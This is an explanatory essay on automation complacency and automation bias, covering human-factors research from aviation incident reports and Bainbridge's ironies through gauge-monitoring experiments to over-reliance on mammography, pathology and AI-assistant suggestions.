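# Automation Complacency and Over-Reliance on Machine Outputs, from Satellite Navigation to Value-at-Risk

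## What over-reliance on machines means

Car satellite navigation (satnav) usually gives correct directions, and drivers who have learned this are prone to two kinds of mistake. They may miss a motorway exit because the device didn't tell them to take it, or turn the wrong way into a one-way street because the device told them to. In both cases, the driver doesn't act on a road sign that shows the correct course.

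Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the missed exit an *omission error*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The wrong turn is a *commission error*, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong instruction or advice. The satnav is an *aid*, a machine that alerts, advises or instructs a person who makes the final decision. A hospital's diagnostic program is also an aid, as is a bank's risk model if a manager reads its estimate of possible losses before deciding how much to stake.

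*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than the situation requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. *Automation bias* means relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A driver using satellite navigation who has stopped reading exit signs is complacent, while one who sees a no-entry sign but follows the spoken directions anyway shows automation bias. Many real cases fit both descriptions. The first driver, for example, neither checked the device nor looked for other evidence. *Verification* means comparing a machine's output with independent information before acting on it, which would have prevented either mistake and taken only a glance.

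The phrase "less than the situation requires" in the definition of complacency depends on a judgement about how much checking is enough. Someone who checks a reliable machine at sensible intervals will still miss an occasional fault, so a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is accepting machine output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right. Operators often do both, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each: pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take control even as it crashed the aircraft, and paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

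| | The person follows the machine | The person rejects the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Correct reliance: the driver takes the exit that the satnav announces | Under-reliance: the driver ignores a correct warning of a closed road |
| **The machine is wrong** | Over-reliance: the driver enters the one-way street, or passes the exit because the satnav is silent | Correct rejection: the driver sees the no-entry sign and goes straight on |

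The machine's silence counts as output here, because a driver who takes it to mean "carry on" is following the machine. The driver has to decide whether to follow the machine without knowing whether it is right. Only checking can settle that in time, and checking takes attention that the driver may want for the traffic. A driver who never checks will still be following correct output on most trips, because the machine is usually right, but will also follow it on the rare day when it is wrong. A long run of good outcomes is therefore weak evidence that anyone was checking.

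The table also simplifies reliance by treating it as either on or off. Lee and See do the same to keep the discussion manageable, but they note that people often rely on a machine by degrees, or on only some of its modes.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude that can lead to it, so over-reliance is not simply too much trust. They define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. In their account, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

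Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a machine they trust. Operators may mean to use an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Whether they use it also depends on their workload and on how confident they are in doing the job by hand. Conversely, a driver lost at night in a strange city may distrust the satnav and follow it anyway because nothing better is available. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure reliance, and a record of what people did is an uncertain guide to what they thought of the machine.

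*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes; when resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how far a person's trust attaches to particular functions and modes of the machine rather than to the whole. Suppose a satnav gives the right instruction 99% of the time on main roads and 70% of the time on farm tracks, and a driver expects it to be right 95% of the time everywhere. That expectation may be about right for a year's driving overall, but it is far too high on farm tracks.

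### What the machine does and what it leaves to the person

Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. In 2000, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a similar division into four stages, any of which a machine may take over wholly or in part. The person's remaining job differs at each stage.

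At the *information acquisition* stage, the machine gathers data, as when a satnav locates the car on a map. The driver still has to read the map, choose a route and drive it, and can catch an error by comparing the map with the view through the windscreen. At the *information analysis* stage, the machine draws a conclusion from the data, such as an arrival time that allows for traffic. The driver still chooses the route, but bases the choice on an estimate whose inputs may be hidden. At the *decision selection* stage, the satnav recommends a turn, and the driver only has to accept or reject the advice and do the driving. At the last stage, *action execution*, the machine acts, as an autopilot does when it flies an aircraft, and the person only has to watch and take over if something goes wrong.

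A machine that acts on its own is no longer an aid in the sense given above, because its decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, so the typical human error with an aid is one of commission, whereas with a machine that acts on its own it is failing to step in. People overseeing such a machine may fall *out of the loop*, meaning they no longer follow what it is doing and are slow to take over.

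### Complacency in the incident reports

The subject began in aviation. In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, wanted people involved in incidents to report them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports and remove identifying details, because NASA had no power to regulate or punish. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Its first quarterly report, by Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Researchers have repeated this definition ever since, including Prinzel (2002) in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*.

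That definition ties a feeling (self-satisfaction) to a behaviour (not watching). Later definitions in aviation tend to do the same. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes a complacent pilot as one who over-relies on the automation, trusts it excessively and then fails to supervise it. But the behaviour can occur without the feeling, as when a pilot stops watching an instrument because three other things need attention.

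Some safety specialists would drop the word "complacency". SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, presents the critics' argument that it is a folk model, an explanation that replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking it down into more specific ones. The criticism has merit, because an investigator who blames a missed fault on complacency, with no other evidence that the crew was complacent, has explained nothing. In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher who worked on cockpit automation, called for experiments on complacency. The experiments that followed gave the word a measurable meaning by testing whether people detect fewer failures when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand.

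### Bainbridge's ironies

Before most of those experiments took place, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how operators come to be in this position. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants and took some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect.

Her argument starts with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove that person from the system. They automate whatever they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which the designers may have provided little support. The two main tasks are monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

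Taking over from a machine requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring can end up performing like a beginner. On taking over, that operator may make the process oscillate and then have trouble telling a fault in the plant from the effects of clumsy control. When an operator has to step in, something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

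Knowledge suffers in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge, but an operator who must respond quickly to a failure does not have that time.

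Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the process is beyond control.

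When decisions can be fully specified, a computer can make them faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so even an alert, practised operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear by what standard that same judgement should accept or reject the results. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

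Bainbridge marked some of the limits of her argument. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, she would have it stop automatically. Where a failure runs its course within seconds, no operator can help, and she wanted a reliable automatic response or, if the consequences of failure were unacceptable, no plant. The ironies apply most strongly to cases in between, such as an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop but leaves the crew some time to act. Bainbridge reported no experiments of her own, and some of her points rest on a single case. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, which shows that operators can also reject a machine. But her claims about fading skill and failing attention could be tested.

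Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since applied the idea to her own discipline, human factors engineering. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem larger, and they apply the word to the discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

### Bias, misuse and abuse

Bainbridge and the incident reports dealt mostly with people who fail to notice problems. Computers that gave advice raised a different concern, which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in 1996. They defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and people keep using this one because, like others, it usually works.

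A year later, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the field under four terms. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which includes poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they traced commonly to false alarms. False alarms often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one in every hundred healthy flights. Over 10,000 flights it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. Crews that ignore the alarm will be right about 99 times in 100, but they will miss the one real fault.

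The fourth term, abuse, refers to designers automating functions, and managers introducing that automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine, leaving what Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an inquiry that stops at the operator who missed the fault may stop too early.

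For years researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewed both and treated them as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Both occur in experts as well as beginners. They interpreted the experiments as showing that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, which explains it largely without the self-satisfaction in the 1976 definition.

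## Why people stop watching a reliable machine

The best-known evidence that competing tasks draw attention away from a machine comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: holding a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to keep the two main ones at a set level, and backing up a machine that monitored four engine gauges for faults.

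*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in what appears to be an earlier account of this experiment, with 24 participants. Normally the pointer on each gauge hovered around the middle. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifted off centre. If the machine detected the shift, a red light came on and the machine corrected the fault within four seconds. If the machine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The experimenters told participants that the machine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, and also told them to focus on the steering and the fuel.

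One group worked with a machine of constant reliability. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 of every 16 (56.25%, although later summaries give 52%) for the other half. For a second group, the machine switched between these two levels every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in both groups.

In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with the variable machine caught more of the faults it missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports averages of 82% for the variable machine and 33% for the constant one. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught about 97% with either machine.

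### What a poor back-up costs

Suppose that a machine misses 12% of faults and a person is its only back-up. The share of faults that gets past both is the machine's miss rate multiplied by the person's:

- If the person catches 97% of the machine's misses, 0.12 × 0.03 = 0.36% of all faults get through.
- If the person catches 33%, 0.12 × 0.67 = about 8% get through.

Out of 1,000 faults, about 4 are missed in the first case and 80 in the second. With no person there, 120 would be missed, so the inattentive back-up catches only a third of the faults that the machine misses.

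The 33% is an average over both reliability levels, so applying it to the better machine alone is an approximation. It is acceptable because Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two halves of the constant group, though with so few people in each half they could have missed a moderate one. The same calculation can be done roughly for the variable machine, which missed about 28% of faults on average. Its users missed 18% of those, so about 5% of all faults went undetected. This is a smaller share than with the better constant machine, even though the variable machine itself missed more than twice as many faults, because people were watching it.

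### Why steadiness matters

Several simpler explanations fail. The two groups' reaction times did not differ, so people with the constant machine were not trading accuracy for speed. Both groups had detected faults equally well by hand beforehand. Steering and fuel management were also about as good in both groups, so the better watchers were not neglecting their other work.

That last result complicates the attention account. If the people with the constant machine had moved their attention from the gauges to the other tasks, they might have done those tasks better, but they did not. Competition between tasks explains why 97% can fall to 33%, but not, by itself, why people with equally heavy workloads watched a variable machine so much more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that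 people form when they first meet it and that similar encounters later reinforce. The view can settle when a machine behaves the same way every time, but a machine that changes every ten minutes keeps disrupting it.

The design may have helped the settled view survive. A correct key press brought the pointer straight back to the centre, but a fault nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds. People who seldom looked at the gauges therefore saw few of the machine's failures and had little reason to look more often. This could be why people supervised a machine that missed seven faults in sixteen no better than one that missed two. The experimenters switched the machine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved, but did not reach the level of the variable group.

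Participants were told to focus on steering and fuel, so those who neglected the gauges were partly doing as asked. The 33% may therefore overstate what people would do if they set their own priorities. But the instruction doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone heard it.

### An experiment that did not find the effect

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for complacency and found little. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had an aid that announced most of these cases but missed two real conflicts, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Based on the schedule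 of events, the aid caught 22 of 24 cases, which made it slightly more reliable than the better gauge monitor of 1993.

Thackray and Touchstone predicted that the aided students would miss more of those conflicts and take longer to see the ones they caught, and that the gap would widen as the session went on. Each of the 20 aided students faced two silent failures, and together they caught 35 of the 40. The unaided students caught 36 of the same 40 conflicts. On the first failure, the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average and the unaided students took 14.1. On the second, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down.

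The result is still some evidence of complacency, because researchers count noticing a failure late as complacency, and the aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to notice the first one. They may have learned from that failure that the aid needed watching. Thackray and Touchstone themselves suggested that motivation kept the aided students attentive. They had told these students that acting as a back-up was an important part of the job, and students in their earlier studies had tended to take such roles seriously. The two groups also rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly.

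The radar students had only one screen to watch and no steering or fuel to manage, so their result fits the 97% that people achieved in 1993 when the gauges were their only task. Together the two experiments suggest that people stop watching a reliable machine only when they also have something else to do.

### A single failure

Both experiments let the machine fail more often than an aircraft system would. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by having the gauge monitor fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first ten minutes or the last ten. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at detecting this failure than they were at detecting engine faults when they monitored the gauges by hand. More of them caught the failure when it happened early in the session than when it happened late. Those who had only the gauges to watch did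 equally well in both periods.

Using a single failure removes one possible objection to the 1993 result. After several misses, a person might reasonably decide how much attention a machine deserves, even if an experimenter might disagree. Here, participants had no earlier failures to learn from. But one failure per session yields only one yes-or-no answer per person, so the method measures only roughly how closely anyone was watching.

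### Looking less, and looking without seeing

Eye-movement recordings can show where people were looking when they missed a fault. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. The recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when they worked by hand, which may explain why they missed it.

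An aid can also take up time that a controller needs to search for conflicts. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, examined cases over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, even though the automatic conflict detector was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between scanning for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts the tool flags. If so, a controller can miss a conflict while working hard on the tool's output, and it would be odd to call that complacency. The suggestion is based on a small number of real events, without an experimental comparison with manual work.

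People can miss faults even when the gauges are where they are already looking. In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues tested whether moving the engine gauges would help by superimposing them on the steering task, so that anyone keeping the target centred had them in view. People still missed faults that the machine had failed to catch. This seems to be a case of what psychologists call *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. A person judging how far a target has drifted can have a shifted pointer in view and not register it.

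Gaze is an imperfect measure of checking. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot may look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it, and may be aware of information without having looked directly at it. Few looks at the radar are good evidence that a controller was not checking much, but many looks are weaker evidence of frequent checking.

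### How rarity makes faults harder to find

The better a machine is, the fewer faults it leaves for the person to find. Suppose a fault occurs once every 100 hours of flying. A machine that catches 99% of these faults leaves the pilot one every 10,000 hours, and a machine that catches 99.9% leaves one every 100,000 hours, which is longer than any pilot's career. Experiments without automation suggest that people are poor at finding things this rare.

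During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed echoes on their screens. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps and report whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times in half an hour. In a two-hour watch, people caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second, and their detection rate did not recover. Researchers call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. Later studies of the same kind found that people also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer.

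The unaided radar students in Oklahoma also did worse over time. Thackray and Touchstone found that the students' average time to notice two aircraft at the same altitude rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. Their time to notice three Xs in place of an altitude, which anyone could see at a glance, did not rise significantly. The students mainly got worse at detecting problems that required comparing one number with another. Many of the faults a machine misses are probably of this kind, because designers can most easily automate the detection of obvious ones.

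Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity separately from the effect of time on watch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), they asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner. They also come to demand stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a faint signal is present, shows why a sensible person would. Let *p* be the probability of a fault. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should report a fault only if

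probability of the evidence given a fault ÷ probability of the evidence given no fault > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

When half of all cases are faults, the right-hand side is 1, and any evidence that favours a fault is enough to report one. When one case in 100 is a fault, the right-hand side is 99, so a faint sign that was worth reporting before no longer is. This rule keeps the total number of mistakes low but misses more of the rare faults. It is a bad rule for a cockpit, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a false alarm.

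Some of the misses in the laboratory seem to come from haste. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people in a similar search correct their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Many of the volunteers had apparently pressed the wrong key out of habit and seen the target just afterwards. Haste of that kind is unlikely to explain the misses in hospitals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 that did not into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When some of them read the same set in a session in which half of the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

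Rarity cannot fully explain the gauge experiment, however, because the people whose machine missed two faults in ten minutes did about as well as those whose machine missed seven. But two faults in ten minutes is still frequent compared with what a pilot would meet, and the search experiments suggest that performance drops most when targets become very rare. Parasuraman and colleagues also expected complacency to limit performance with machines that are at least 99% reliable. The experiments on rarity make that plausible, though none of them had people rely on a machine to find the target.

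### What people say about their trust

In the early 1990s Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure how prone people are to complacency. The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale asks how far people trust and rely on everyday automated devices. Across this line of work, the trust people report has been weakly related to how well they monitor automation.

The weak link between people's attitudes to machines and how closely they monitor them fits Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A questionnaire about machines in general is a poor guide to how someone will treat one gauge monitor in its third half-hour. People may also check a reliable machine rarely because it is rational to spend their attention elsewhere, whatever they feel about the machine. The weak link is stronger evidence against the old idea of complacency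 as self-satisfaction than against the behaviour that the experiments measured.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has argued with David Woods and later with Erik Hollnagel that human factors relies too much on folk models, citing complacency as a main example. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argue that such models replace one label with another, that no result could prove them wrong, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

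Dekker returned to the argument in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), criticising the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. That model links complacency to biased attention and to a loss of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Dekker cited the psychologist John Flach's warning that such models are circular. An investigator blames a pilot's loss of situation awareness on complacency, then cites that loss as evidence that the pilot was complacent.

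Defenders of situation awareness, mental workload and trust reply that researchers can define each concept by a procedure for measuring it, and that many experiments support these concepts. Complacency could be defended in a similar way, by defining it as whatever difference appears between monitoring with the machine and monitoring by hand. Dekker objects that a definition by measurement can be consistent without representing anything in the world.

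The experimenters have the better case on falsification. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that aided students would miss more conflicts, and the prediction failed. Researchers then added the condition that people must be busy with other tasks. A critic could say this rescued the idea, but they tested that condition too, and people with nothing else to do caught nearly everything. Measuring the controllers' eye movements can also avoid Flach's circularity, because an experimenter can count looks at a radar screen without knowing whether the controller missed the conflict.

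The criticism that the term "complacency" covers too much is harder to answer. Controllers who look at the radar less and people who look straight at a gauge without seeing the fault are doing different things, and calling both complacent does little to help predict what either will do next. In an accident, there is also no second crew flying the same route by hand for comparison, so investigators cannot rely on the experiments to name complacency as the cause.

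Hollnagel and Dekker trace the trouble in their discipline to a widely shared view of people as components of a work system, a mechanical analogy they follow back to Newton and the eighteenth-century philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie. The calculation that gave 0.36% and 8% treats people this way, since it multiplies a person's failure rate by a machine's as if each were a property of a separate part. In the experiments, the person's rate of catching faults rose from 33% to 82% when the machine's reliability varied, and to about 97% when the other tasks were removed. An engineer who enters a fixed detection rate for the operator in a safety calculation is therefore also making assumptions about the machine and the operator's other work.

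## Why people follow a machine that is wrong

In the gauge experiments the machine failed silently, and people missed the fault because their attention was elsewhere. That doesn't explain commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the machine. They have noticed its output, and the evidence against it is often on the same panel.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives three reasons why people follow a machine that is wrong. Following it takes less thought than weighing the evidence, and people credit it with better judgement than their own. They may also feel less responsible when they share a task with it. Psychologists have found that people often try less hard in a group than alone (*social loafing*), and a person may treat a machine like another member of the crew.

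These causes lead to different predictions. If people follow wrong advice to save effort, they should follow it much less when checking takes no effort. If they overrate the machine, those who think most highly of it should follow it most. And if responsibility matters, people who feel answerable for the result should check more.

### Two engines and a false alarm

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had pilots decide which of two engines to shut down during a simulated flight. The computer indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, 75% of pilots with an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. The situation was evidently confusing even with a paper checklist, so the electronic checklist accounts for only the difference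 of 50 percentage points.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. During one simulated flight, a message falsely warned of an engine fire, and no other instrument showed one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a real fire, but all of the pilots shut down the engine, and 67% later recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

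Shutting down the engine can be excused as caution, since an aircraft can usually fly on without one engine, while ignoring a real fire may destroy it. The false memories are harder to excuse that way. The pilots seem to have filled in the signs that normally accompany a fire, so a pilot can sincerely report having verified a warning without having done so. Investigators who interview a crew after an incident therefore can't assume that a sincere report is accurate.

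### Gauges that were always right

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that appears to be the one she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and told them how to respond, but it missed six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

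Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Anyone who looked only at the total would think the aid was a success and miss how badly the students using it did when it failed.

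The students thought the aid was fallible. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also seemed to gain little by relying on it. They steered no better than the unaided students, found the task as difficult, and reported as much effort, even if skipping the checks saved them some.

A questionnaire after the session gave some support to the other two causes. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match), and so did students who said it let them offload responsibility (0.66). But they answered afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. According to the table of correlations, students who estimated that the aid erred more often made fewer mistakes, but the report's text gives the opposite conclusion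 about perceived reliability.

### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and decided the machine was more likely to be right. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that told readers what both the machine and the gauges showed. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, in which the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied from 50% to 90%.

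The students mostly chose the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Scenarios about a car (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students) also produced no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find.

This is the strongest support for the effort explanation in the early experiments, since the bias vanished once checking took no effort. But the students had nothing else to do, were in no danger, and knew exactly how far to trust each source, whereas pilots rarely know exactly how reliable an instrument is.

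Students in the reactor scenario also showed a bias toward shutdown. In more than two-thirds of their choices, they sided with whichever source called for it, computer or gauges. In many experiments, the aid recommends acting while the gauges imply doing nothing, so some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for action. That preference cannot explain the 1992 wrong-engine result, because shutting down either engine was an action.

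### Sharing the task

The responsibility explanation comes from research on groups. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. She then tested whether a second person would protect a crew from a faulty aid, and found that 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. Across the experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been busy rather than idle.

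Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in their 1998 flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots tend both to check and to feel accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a clearer effect among students, who made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel so responsible that being held accountable in an experiment adds little.

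### Marks on medical images

A doctor reading an X-ray has no gauge that is always right. The image is ambiguous, and the doctor might reasonably give some weight to a program's output, so it is harder to tell when the doctor has relied on the program too much.

Breast-screening clinics began using programs that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram years before the current wave of AI. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues asked 20 readers to judge 60 cases, half of them cancers, with such a program's marks. They had chosen an unusually large share of cancers for which the program's output was wrong. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the marks. Of the cancers that the program had left unmarked, readers without it detected 46% and readers with it detected 21%. If the two groups were equally skilled, which is an assumption because they took part in separate studies, readers using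 the program missed more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have caught.

Both groups had to examine every film, so the aided readers were not simply neglecting a display. Alberdi (2009) later argued that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce such errors and training or new procedures do not address all of them. A reader might search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or might notice a faint shadow and take the missing mark as a sign that the shadow is harmless. Telling readers to search harder would not prevent the second error, because they have already seen the shadow.

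Later programs assess the whole image. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped a good deal, but even they were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Because these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than reading with and without the program, the difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

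In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the harm more directly. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round they did half of the images under time pressure. The AI system improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without it accepted its wrong estimate. An earlier review had found similar rates, 6% to 11%, in other medical specialties. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same estimate twice.

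Because the answers were percentages, experts could also move part of the way towards the machine. A common measure of this is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it fully. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the program gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5, because the pathologist moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the program's estimate. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people on average move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program influenced the final estimate almost as much as the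 expert's own first judgement did.

Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the expert's own estimate. It is harmful when the expert moves just as far towards a bad estimate. Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts who had more experience, or more confidence in their unaided judgement, relied less on the program. This fits the idea that people defer when they think the machine is better than they are.

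### Advice from AI assistants

Unlike cockpit aids and mammography programs, which do one job each, AI assistants answer questions on almost anything. Their users often ask because they do not know the answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task (labelling or extracting data). Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This effort came after the error had been found. Older accounts tend to leave out that people can save work by not acting on what they suspect, as well as by not checking. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors, so the experiment supports both the effort and superior-ability explanations.

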